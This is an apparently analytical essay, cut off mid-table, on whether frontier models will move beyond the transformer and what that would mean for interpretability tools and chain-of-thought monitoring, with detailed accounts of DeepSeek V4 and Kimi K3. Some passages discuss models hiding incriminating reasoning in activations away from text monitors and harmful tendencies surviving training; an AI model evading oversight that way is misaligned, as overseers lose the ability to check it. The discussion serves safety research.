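# Will frontier AI leave the transformer before transformative AI arrives?

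## What would count as leaving the transformer, and why it matters for safety

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes a sequence of symbols, usually pieces of text, and predicts the next one. Eight researchers at Google described it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and it is now the standard design for language models. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) write in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it underlies nearly all frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones at a given time. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that their field mainly studies transformers because assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on them.

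An architecture is the fixed pattern of calculations a network performs, as distinct from its weights, the (often billions of) numbers that training sets. Researchers built most of their tools for reading and adjusting a language model's internals on transformers, so a change of architecture could leave some of those tools useless. The worry is that this will happen before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Today's tools will at least fit the models that matter most if those models are still transformers at that point. Otherwise, researchers will have to adapt the tools or build new ones, possibly in a hurry.

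### How a transformer works

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. The network looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. Each embedding had 512 entries in the smaller of the two 2017 models. The network then adds another vector to mark the token's position, because attention alone does not account for word order.

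The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 of these blocks.

Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of one token's query with the key of every token it may draw on. The result is a score that is high when the two vectors point the same way. The scores become weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

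$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. Without this scaling, the weights could concentrate on a single token, and the learning signal would nearly vanish. In a language model, a mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so each prediction can use only the tokens before it.

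Each attention layer runs several of these calculations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices. Suppose the text so far is "The dogs that Maria saw in the park". At the position of "park", a head might put most of its weight on "dogs", which brings in the information that the next verb should be "were" and not "was".

The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. In the 2017 model, it expands the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, sets the negative entries to zero, and shrinks the result back to 512. Barez and colleagues write that, roughly, attention moves information between positions, while feed-forward layers transform it and often supply stored facts.

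Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that after block $\ell$ the vector is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the contributions of each attention and feed-forward layer. (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron, is another name for the feed-forward layer, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel: every layer reads from it and adds to it through linear maps, and what one layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it. They also point out that so thoroughly linear a stream is very unusual among neural networks.

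After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Training starts from random weights. The network predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. This process repeats many times. The smaller 2017 model trained for 100,000 steps, which took twelve hours on eight graphics processors.

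The transformer's advantage over earlier recurrent networks was largely speed. A recurrent network processes a sequence in order, so n tokens take n successive steps, whereas an attention layer handles all the positions of a training text at once. However, comparing every token with every other takes an amount of computation that grows with the square of the text's length. A running model also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, already suggested restricting attention to a neighbourhood of each token for very long sequences.

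### What each tool needs from a model

White-box methods use a model's weights, gradients, or activations (the vectors it computes while running). Their architectural requirements differ considerably.

Gradient-based editing requires the least of a network's architecture. An engineer defines a measure of some unwanted behaviour, uses backpropagation to find how each weight affects that measure, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Ordinary fine-tuning works this way, and narrower versions alter only the weights that seem to hold a particular fact. The method requires only that small changes in the weights produce calculable changes in the output, which is true of practically any network trained by gradient descent.

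A linear probe is a simple classifier for activations. Researchers collect the vectors that a model produces on, say, true and false statements, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. The probe then scores any new vector by its projection onto that direction. Probing needs only activations and labelled examples, and researchers were already using it on other kinds of network before 2017. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vector, but not that the model uses it.

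A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Researchers usually use one because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model packs more concepts into a vector than the vector has entries, so single entries represent several concepts at once. Ideally, each feature in the longer list matches one concept that a person would recognise. This tool, too, needs only activations. Its weakness is that researchers study it in place of the model itself, and Barez and colleagues warn that failing to find a "deception" mechanism in it does not show that the model has none.

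A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations during a run to shift its behaviour in a particular way. One well-known example makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Steering vectors can be added in any network, but they are much more useful with a shared residual stream, because a single addition remains available to every later layer.

The logit lens depends directly on the residual stream. It takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last, to get a provisional prediction. The tuned lens first applies a correction learned for each layer. Both assume that the middle and final layers use roughly the same coordinates, and that the output is a prediction for one position.

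Attention-head analysis is the most closely tied to the transformer. Researchers trace where information came from using a head's softmax weights, which show how much each token drew on each earlier one. Circuit analysis looks for a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. Elhage and colleagues used it to find "induction heads" in small models without feed-forward layers. These are heads in two successive layers that together find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The general idea of a circuit comes from earlier work on image-recognition networks, but the version that maps queries, keys and values can't be used on a model without attention.

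Most of these tools are linear, and it is a little surprising that they work on a deep nonlinear network. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture explains why they do. The argument assumes an additive residual stream, linear maps that carry information out of it, the same weights at every position, and a linear output layer. Under these assumptions, any feature that the model passes on through a linear map must lie in the same part of the vector space in every context, so a linear probe can find it there.

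To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the model still arranged the numbers in a circle, and then the probe worked as well. So a model with a nonlinear output can learn a layout that a linear probe can read, but it doesn't have to.

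This is a toy task, and the theorem covers only features that a linear map can recover, so the definition already assumes much of the conclusion. The assumptions are still informative because they don't include the softmax. A design that mixed tokens another way, but kept an additive stream and a linear output, would meet most of the conditions.

A method can also work on a new model when a trained instance of it does not. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested ordinary probes by moving them between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two transformers with the same number of layers and the same vector length. On trivia tasks, the transferred probes scored an average of 48.0 on a scale where 50 is guessing, compared with 96.6 for probes used on the model they were trained on. Describing the activations relative to a shared set of 300 anchors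 raised the transferred score to 94.0. Researchers therefore have to retrain or translate their probes for each new model even when the architecture stays the same, so they already do some of the work that a new architecture would require.

Smaller changes also cause problems. Many current transformers replace the feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks from which a router picks a few for each token. In activation patching, a common test in circuit analysis, researchers replace an activation with one from another run and measure the effect. In a mixture-of-experts model, the replacement can also change which experts the later layers use, and Barez and colleagues note that its direct effect is then hard to separate from the effect of the changed routing.

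### Reading a model's reasoning is a separate method

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a monitor can scan that text for signs of misbehaviour. This requires no access to weights or activations, but it still depends on the model's architecture.

Within a single run of a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Korbak and colleagues explain that a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and then processes it as input. A calculation with more successive steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through the text at some point. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what the chain of thought contains.

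They caution that the written part of a model's reasoning may be harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations, and that some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning. They also list new architectures among the threats, since a model that carried its reasoning forward in vectors might not need to write any of it down. Probes and steering vectors could still work well on such a model, but a text monitor might have no reasoning to read.

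### The argument from full access

Access to a model's internals is one of the main reasons some people expect alignment (getting an AI to do what its operators intend) to go well. Belrose (2023) calls this the white-box argument in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Parents and animal trainers can barely observe the brain they are trying to influence. Scanners pick up only coarse traces of its activity, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the human brain's 86 billion neurons. Parents and trainers therefore have to rely on example, reward and punishment, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. Developers of an artificial network have "full read-write access", so they can inspect every weight and compute which change to each one would most improve the behaviour they are measuring.

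Belrose adds that gradient descent is very hard to deceive, because it takes into account everything the network computes. A secret plan to kill people would not improve the model's scores, and training would tend to remove it because gradient descent favours simple solutions. Quintin Pope and Belrose developed the case later that year in the essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

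In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, one of the more useful replies to that essay, safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) proposes dropping the terms "white box" and "black box" and agreeing on two facts instead. First, anyone who has a language model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which nobody can do with even a mouse brain. Second, finding a satisfying explanation for why the model answered "apple" rather than "banana" could take decades of work.

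Byrnes's larger objection is that the essay treats properties of current language models as evidence about whatever powerful AI comes later. Byrnes has in mind "brain-like" AI, which learns by reinforcement and keeps changing its weights as it works. Pope and Belrose count it as an advantage that developers can reset a model and repeat an experiment exactly, but a system that has learned something since the last trial is no longer the same system. People can also keep a desire secret for years without their brains overwriting it, so an argument that learning removes hidden aims does not hold for every kind of learner.

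In Belrose's view, the argument applies to any system that developers shape with white-box optimisation, even one that doesn't resemble a language model. Belrose also thought developers could include the continued learning in their experiments.

Belrose seems to be right on the narrow point about architecture. Byrnes is mostly describing a different way of training, which somebody could try on a transformer, and a new architecture could still learn by predicting the next token. Researchers can inspect the weights and compute the gradients of any model trained by gradient descent on a digital computer. But a new architecture could make those numbers harder to interpret, because researchers developed their tools for interpreting them on transformers.

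How much that loss would matter depends on how far one trusts gradient descent to produce a safe model without anyone understanding the result. Belrose's case is weakest for a harmful tendency that never shows in training. Such a tendency doesn't lower the model's measured performance, so only the preference for simplicity works against it, and how strong that preference is in large models is an open question. Anyone who doubts that it is strong enough will want the other tools as a check, but those tools are also unproven. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

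### Two readings of "transformer-like"

People betting on the transformer's future have already had trouble defining what counts as one. *Is attention all you need?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, copies a wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush over whether a "Transformer-like model" will still lead most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. The proposition itself does not define "Transformer-like." Would-be bettors on another question, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, asked whether Mamba and diffusion models count.

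Written definitions of a transformer differ. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* resolves yes only if attention does more than half of the mixing of information between tokens, measured by parameters. Linear attention counts, but state-space models such as Mamba do not, which is a fine distinction because both replace the growing cache with a fixed-size memory. A model with one softmax layer for every three linear-attention layers would pass, while one with the same ratio of softmax to Mamba layers would fail. *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, also on Manifold, is looser. It requires self-attention or a close approximation, but allows recurrent connections, added state layers and parallel decoding.

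People usually mean one of two things when they call a model transformer-like. On the strict reading, every layer uses softmax attention, has its own weights, and runs once per token. On the broad reading, the model only needs a stack of blocks joined by a residual stream, with softmax attention in at least some of them. Many changes since 2017 fit even the strict reading. It includes GPT-style models, which dropped the separate encoder that the original used for translation, Meta's Llama 3, in which groups of heads share keys and values, and mixture-of-experts models.

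| Model | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of softmax attention with linear-attention or state-space layers | No: some layers lack softmax attention | Yes |
| Looped model, which passes a token's vector through the same layers several times | No: layers run more than once per token | Yes |
| Pure state-space model | No | No: it has no softmax attention anywhere |
| Diffusion language model with a transformer as its denoiser | No: the stack runs repeatedly over the same positions | Yes |

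The diffusion model is the most debatable entry. It produces text by refining many positions at once over a series of passes, and its denoiser, the network that does the refining, can be an ordinary stack of softmax-attention blocks. Judged by a single pass, such a model would count as a transformer even on the strict reading. It does not count as one here because its layers run many times before a token is final.

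The broad reading is generous enough to include a hundred-layer model with a single softmax layer, although attention patterns would then reveal very little about how information moved. Neither reading matches exactly where the tools work. The diffusion model satisfies the broad reading but has no single next token, and much interpretability work uses the predicted next token, for instance "yes" or "no" to a malicious request, as its sign of what a model is about to do. A looped model also satisfies the broad reading, but it weakens the argument that long reasoning must go through text. A pure state-space model such as Mamba satisfies neither reading, but it has activations to probe and gradients to follow, and its layers still add their outputs to a residual stream.

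## DeepSeek V4 compared with the transformer of 2017

DeepSeek V4 is useful for measuring how much the design has changed, because the Chinese company DeepSeek published its weights and a long technical report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither for their best models. V4 came out on April 24, 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, about 25,000 times as many as the smaller 2017 model. It has 61 blocks, while the 2017 model had six to read the source sentence and six to write the translation. Its context, the text it can use at once, can be up to a million tokens long.

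Even so, the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that the models "retain the Transformer" architecture. In the model card, DeepSeek (2026) lists three changes from the previous generation: a new form of attention, a wider residual stream and a different training algorithm. The other differences from the 2017 transformer had accumulated in the years between.

In the table, a refinement keeps the old calculation and adjusts it, while a replacement does the same job with a different calculation.

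| Part | Smaller 2017 model | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | A vector added to each embedding | A rotation of queries and keys inside attention | Replacement |
| Normalization | On the running vector, after each addition | On each layer's input, with a simpler formula | Refinement |
| Feed-forward layer | One network | 385 networks, of which 7 run for each token | Refinement |
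| Attention | 8 heads, each with its own keys and values for every token | 128 heads that share compressed entries | Refinement of the softmax step, replacement of what it draws on |
| Residual stream | One vector of 512 entries | Four vectors of 7,168 entries each | Refinement |

### Position, normalization and feed-forward layers

The 2017 model marked a token's position once, by adding a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to its embedding. V4 uses rotary position embedding, as most language models now do. This method rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

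$$(R_i q)^{\top}(R_j k) = q^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k$$

so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens and not on where they stand in the text. V4 rotates only 64 of the 512 entries in each query. Nothing of the old calculation is left, which makes this a replacement, but a minor one. The residual stream simply no longer starts out with a position vector mixed into it.

Normalization rescales vectors to keep their entries in a workable range. The 2017 model normalized the residual stream itself after every addition, by subtracting the mean of the entries and dividing by their standard deviation. V4 uses RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square. Like most recent models, V4 normalizes the copy of the stream that each layer takes as input, not the stream itself. Because of this change, a typical transformer of the early 2020s fits the description of a purely additive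 residual stream better than the original did.

V4's feed-forward layers are mixtures of experts. In V4-Pro, each one contains a shared expert that always runs and 384 others, from which a router picks six for each token. In the first three of these layers, a fixed rule picks the experts based on the token's identity. Each token therefore uses only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3%. Each expert is still a small feed-forward network, but it has a newer activation function and, unlike the 2017 layer, shrinks the vector from 7,168 entries to 3,072 before expanding it again. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in the training loss to extreme values in these layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It found two fixes that work, but says in its technical report that nobody yet understands why.

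### What attention costs

Developers want to change attention because it takes so much computation on long texts. A text of $n$ tokens takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons per head, so a text 100 times as long needs 10,000 times as many. The work of the feed-forward layers grows only in proportion to length, so in long enough texts attention takes most of the computation.

Memory grows more slowly, but it often runs out first. Take a model with 61 layers, in which each layer stores keys and values for eight heads of 128 entries, at two bytes per number. This is a common arrangement and already an economical one, because groups of heads share their keys and values. One token then occupies

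$$61 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 \approx 250{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

where one factor of two is for storing both a key and a value, and the other is for the bytes. That is 0.25 MB per token, or about 250 GB for a million tokens: three times the memory of an 80 GB Nvidia H100 processor, for a single conversation. If each of 128 heads kept its own keys and values, as heads did in 2017, the cache would take up about 4 TB.

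None of this mattered much when people used language models for short chats. It matters more for agents, which are models that work through long tasks by calling software tools. An agent appends the result of every tool call to its context, and Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) points out that every later token then requires computing attention over all of it.

DeepSeek's prices indicate how much rereading goes on. For V4.1-Flash, which succeeded V4 in September 2026, the company's off-peak rates per million tokens are 0.3 cents for cached input, 15 cents for new input and 60 cents for output, according to Carl Franzen (2026) of the technology outlet VentureBeat. Cached input is 50 times cheaper than new input, yet DeepSeek (2026) says it often accounts for a large share of an agent's running costs. A company that shrinks the cache can therefore undercut its competitors.

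### Compressed attention, step by step

V4 alternates two kinds of attention layer. The first, Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), works as follows in V4-Pro:

1. The layer computes a 512-entry vector for every token and merges each group of four tokens into one entry by a weighted average. The weights come from a softmax over learned scores, so training determines which tokens count most. Each average also takes in the previous four tokens, through a second set of vectors, so that neighbouring entries overlap.
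2. A small scoring step called the lightning indexer rates every compressed entry for its relevance to the current token. It uses shorter vectors and low-precision arithmetic to keep this cheap. The score of entry $s$ for token $t$ is

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_h w_{t,h}\,\text{ReLU}\left(q_{t,h}\cdot k_s\right)$$

   where $h$ runs over 64 small indexer heads, $w_{t,h}$ is the weight of each head, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.
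3. The layer keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores and ignores the rest.
4. All 128 heads run softmax attention over those entries, each of which serves as both key and value.

Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap, and skips the search. At a million tokens, this leaves only about 7,800 entries, few enough for every token to attend to all of them. A CSA layer at that length attends to 1,024 of 250,000 entries. CSA layers therefore attend to a few old passages in fair detail, while HCA layers cover the whole context at very low resolution.

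Both kinds also attend to the latest 128 tokens in uncompressed form. Without this window, a token could not attend to its nearest neighbours, because it could use only groups that were complete before it.

*DeepSeek-V4* puts the model's cache at about 2% of the one in the worked example, or roughly 5 GB at a million tokens. The published settings give the same figure. A V4 entry takes 576 bytes, because most of its numbers need one byte each and a single entry serves as both key and value for all the heads. The example model uses 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, about seven times as much, before any merging. Merging four tokens into one entry in about half the layers and 128 in the others shrinks the cache by nearly another factor of seven, even counting the indexer's own keys. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model designs, separates the savings in the same way. He writes that DeepSeek's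 earlier models made each entry smaller, while CSA and HCA reduce the number of entries. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, attributes a factor of two to sharing keys and values alone.

DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, already had compact cache entries and a sparse search. DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per generated token and 10% of its cache, even though V4-Pro runs more parameters for each token. Its estimates for the smaller V4-Flash are 10% and 7%. The savings are smaller on short texts, where attention is a small part of the computation.

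Attention in DeepSeek V4 takes much less compute than in the 2017 transformer, but the total still grows with the square of the sequence length $n$. For each token, the indexer scores $n/4$ entries and an HCA layer attends to $n/128$.

V4-Pro becomes less accurate on very long texts. Hugging Face reports that when the model has to find the right one of eight similar passages, it scores above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but only 0.59 at a million. Models with full attention also get worse at long range, and according to the technical report, V4-Pro scores higher than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic long-context tests, so it's hard to say how much of the drop is due to compression.

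V4 is transformer-like even on the strict reading. The only change to the softmax is a learned extra term in the denominator, which lets a head's weights add up to less than one, so a head can contribute almost nothing when its contribution wouldn't be useful. But the strict reading doesn't depend on what the softmax is applied to. A researcher could still see a V4 head linking "park" to "dogs" a few words earlier, but if "dogs" were ten pages back, the attention weight would fall on an entry that blends it with up to 127 other tokens.

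### From one residual stream to four

Until recently the residual stream looked like the most settled part of the whole design. It comes from ResNet, an image-recognition network of the mid-2010s, and Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, observe that it kept its original form for a decade while the layers around it changed. Hyper-connections, a proposal from 2024, widen it into several parallel streams. V4 has four. If the rows of $X_\ell$ are the four vectors before layer $\ell$, the update is

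$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\,F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

Here $A_\ell$ is a set of four weights that blend the streams into one input, $F_\ell$ is the attention or feed-forward layer, $C_\ell$ spreads that layer's output over the streams, and $B_\ell$ is a four-by-four matrix that mixes the streams. The model recomputes $A_\ell$, $B_\ell$ and $C_\ell$ for each token. With one stream and all three equal to one, the formula reduces to the ordinary residual connection.

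This design is attractive because it adds room in the stream without making the layers larger. Most of the benefit seems to come from the mixing by $B_\ell$, which accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 total improvement in training loss in an early test by Xie and colleagues.

Mixing also made the original version unstable. A signal that crosses many layers gets multiplied by many of these matrices, and nothing stopped the product from growing. In a model with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues measured amplification of up to about 3,000 times, and the loss jumped at around step 12,000. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires each $B_\ell$ to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to one. The product of such matrices is another of the same kind, and none of them can make a signal grow. The model approximates this by making all the entries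 positive and then rescaling columns and rows in turn, 20 times over. Because the result is approximate, some amplification remains, but it peaked at about 1.6 times.

With this change, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 51.0 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning questions, compared with 43.8 for the same design with one stream. On MMLU, a broad exam, it scored 63.4 against 59.0. Training took 6.7% longer.

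How much of the old stream survives? Because the columns of $B_\ell$ sum to one, mixing moves content between streams without altering their total:

$$\mathbf{1}^{\top}X_{\ell+1} = \mathbf{1}^{\top}X_\ell + (\mathbf{1}^{\top}C_\ell)\,F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of four ones. Anyone who adds up the four vectors gets back something very like an ordinary residual stream, in which each layer's output carries its own scale factor. The matrix also moves whole vectors around and does not rearrange their entries, so a direction that represents some concept should keep its meaning when it passes from one stream to another. Both facts are encouraging for probes and steering vectors.

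However, no layer takes the plain total as its input. Each takes a blend whose proportions vary from token to token, so something written to the stream may reach one later layer strongly and another hardly at all. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun studying how trained models use the separate streams. The change is mathematically a refinement, since the old connection is a special case of the new one. It is also the change in V4 that comes closest to affecting what the white-box toolkit relies on.

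### Most earlier proposals failed

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer since 2017, but most were never widely adopted. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of these changes in a single codebase at Google and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. The exceptions were mostly small changes, such as RMSNorm and new activation functions, or designs with many more parameters, such as mixtures of experts. V4 uses all three. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures and found that their ranking changed with size, so results from small models were a poor guide to large ones.

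Those results reflect the scale of experiments at the time. Narang's group trained models that would now count as small, on short texts, where more efficient attention had little benefit.

Early attempts to reduce the computation attention requires did fare badly. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), by Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, surveys them. Performer and Linformer, both from 2020, approximated the full table of attention scores. Performer did worse at generating text than at filling in blanks, and Linformer could not be used in a GPT-style model at all. Sparse Transformers (2019) and Longformer (2020) used fixed patterns to skip most of the comparisons, which hurt performance on tasks that depended on details far apart in the text. Fichtl and colleagues judge the early approximations to be no longer competitive. The sparse designs had more lasting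 influence. Sliding windows are now routine, and V4 learns to select relevant entries, where the sparse designs used fixed rules.

The same survey supports a narrower claim than the one it is often cited for, that nothing has displaced the transformer. On October 2, 2025, Fichtl and colleagues looked at the leaderboards of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and found no model in the top ten known to use an alternative to full attention. Only one such model, MiniMax-Text-01, made the top 30 of any leaderboard. The companies behind most of the top models don't disclose their designs, so some of those models could use an alternative that isn't publicly known. Among small models of roughly a billion parameters, the alternatives did much better, and some beat transformers of similar size on several tests.

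The finding is now out of date. In an update dated May 13, 2026, Fichtl and colleagues report that several new models had ranked as high as the top five for web development and the top 20 for text. Their examples include V4, Google's Gemma 4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. All four mix full or compressed attention with a sparse or local kind, so full attention in every layer is no longer the rule among top-ranked models, although softmax attention still is.

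By September 2026 even that had partly changed. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, an Alibaba survey (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), classifies 58 published model designs. None of the six from 2022 and 2023 combined different kinds of attention or memory, but nine of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 did, as did 17 of the 27 from 2026. The survey also lists the attention structure of eleven leading open-weight models. Six of them, including V4-Pro, use some form of softmax attention throughout. The other five, including Kimi K3 and three Qwen models, use linear attention in most of their layers. Those five fail the strict reading, but all eleven pass the broad one because each keeps some layers that can look up earlier text directly.

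### Does past stability predict more of it?

The transformer has survived nine years of attempts to replace it, which is some reason to expect it to survive a few more. Compressed attention strengthens that case if the size of the cache is the main reason to abandon softmax attention, because V4 cuts the cache by about 98%, from 250 GB to 5 GB at a million tokens. The fixed-size memory of linear attention would be smaller still, but switching to it would now save less than 5 GB.

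It also has a weakness, because a fixed amount of memory cannot hold an unlimited amount of earlier text. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) proves that any method whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the input's length must lose accuracy on tasks such as finding similar documents, which a transformer with one layer and one head can do. The result concerns very long inputs and doesn't establish how large the loss would be at the lengths people use. It does suggest that some full comparison of tokens will remain worth the computation.

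The residual connection is a good reason to distrust the argument that the transformer will last because it has lasted so far. By the autumn of 2025, the residual connection had kept the same form for ten years, longer than the transformer had existed, so the same reasoning would have predicted another year without change. Xie and colleagues published a modified version that December, and about four months later it was in a DeepSeek V4 model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

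DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report that V4's design was a risk. It called the design "bold", said it had kept many components it had already tested, and promised to simplify the result. DeepSeek then redesigned the architecture again. V4.1-Flash, released on September 10, belongs to what the company calls a "new architecture family". Like the 2017 transformer, it has an encoder and a decoder, and it uses 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. Its later layers can reuse cached entries from earlier ones, and its cache needs a quarter of the fast memory that V4-Flash's did. DeepSeek began phasing out V4-Pro less than five months after releasing it.

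The most lasting feature of the 2017 design is the way its parts connect. Each layer takes in a vector for each token and adds a vector back. Even with hyper-connections, a layer still receives and outputs one vector per token. A company can therefore replace one part without changing the rest. This also makes softmax attention easier to replace, because a linear-attention layer fits in the same place. The record since 2017 is therefore fairly good evidence that models will remain transformers in the broad sense, but poor evidence that they will in the strict sense, since nearly half of the leading open models already failed the strict definition by September.

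More efficient attention also weakens only one kind of reason to leave the transformer. V4-Pro can run a calculation through 61 blocks before it produces a token, compared with six in the 2017 decoder, but the number is still fixed, so longer reasoning still has to be written out as text.

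## Kimi K3 and the partial replacement of attention by recurrent layers

DeepSeek V4 keeps softmax attention in every layer but shrinks the attention cache. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026, removes softmax attention from most layers. In 69 of its 93 layers, a fixed-size memory replaces the cache. These layers are recurrent, meaning they update the memory one token at a time, as recurrent networks did before the transformer. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, so it is the largest public test of whether recurrent layers can replace most attention layers.

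### How a fixed-size memory works

If attention skips the softmax, each value's weight is just the dot product of the query and that value's key, and the multiplications can happen in a different order:

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}(q_t^{\top}k_i)\,v_i=\Big(\sum_{i\le t}k_i v_i^{\top}\Big)^{\top}q_t=S_t^{\top}q_t$$

The sum in brackets does not involve the query. A layer can therefore store that sum, a matrix $S$, and discard the individual keys and values. For each new token it makes one addition:

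$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^{\top}$$

This is linear attention. The work per token stays the same however long the text gets, and so does the size of $S$.

But if the layer simply adds each new value to its memory, it doesn't replace the old one. *Kimi K3*, a guide from SGLang, an open-source project for running language models, gives a simple example. If the layer stores the value 1 under a key and later stores 4 under the same key, it retrieves 5. Similarly, if a text gives Maria's address as Lisbon and later as Oslo, the layer might retrieve a blend of the two.

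The delta rule corrects this. Before writing, the layer looks up what the memory already returns for the current key, and then adds only the difference between that and the new value:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}^{\top}k_t)^{\top}$$

Keys have length one, and $\beta_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. In the example, $\beta_t$ is 1, and the layer retrieves 1, adds 3, and then retrieves 4. With $\beta_t$ at one half, it would add 1.5 and then retrieve 2.5.

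The same formula is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between what the memory returns and what it should return, as Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. In effect, each head contains a tiny linear model that keeps training while the large model runs, although the large model's weights stay fixed.

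The delta rule replaces an old entry only when a new token has a similar key. Everything else stays and takes up room. Gated DeltaNet, an earlier design, therefore also multiplies the whole matrix by a number slightly below one before each write, so that old entries fade. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, gave each row of the matrix its own rate of fading. Their version, which K3 uses, is Kimi Delta Attention (KDA):

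$$S_t=(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha_t$ lists 128 decay rates, which the model recomputes for every token. Some rows can therefore keep information for a long time while others lose it quickly. The refinement seems to help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

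The decay also conveys word order, because older entries have decayed more times. K3 has no position encoding, even in its softmax layers.

State-space models such as Mamba reach nearly the same place from a different starting point. They descend from equations that engineers use for physical systems, in which a hidden state changes with time and with each input:

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

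Mamba computes these coefficients from the current token. $B_t$ then does the job of a key, $x_t$ of a value and $C_t$ of a query. The comparison of update rules in *Kimi Linear* makes the family resemblance plain:

| Design | Update of the memory | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^{\top}$ | |
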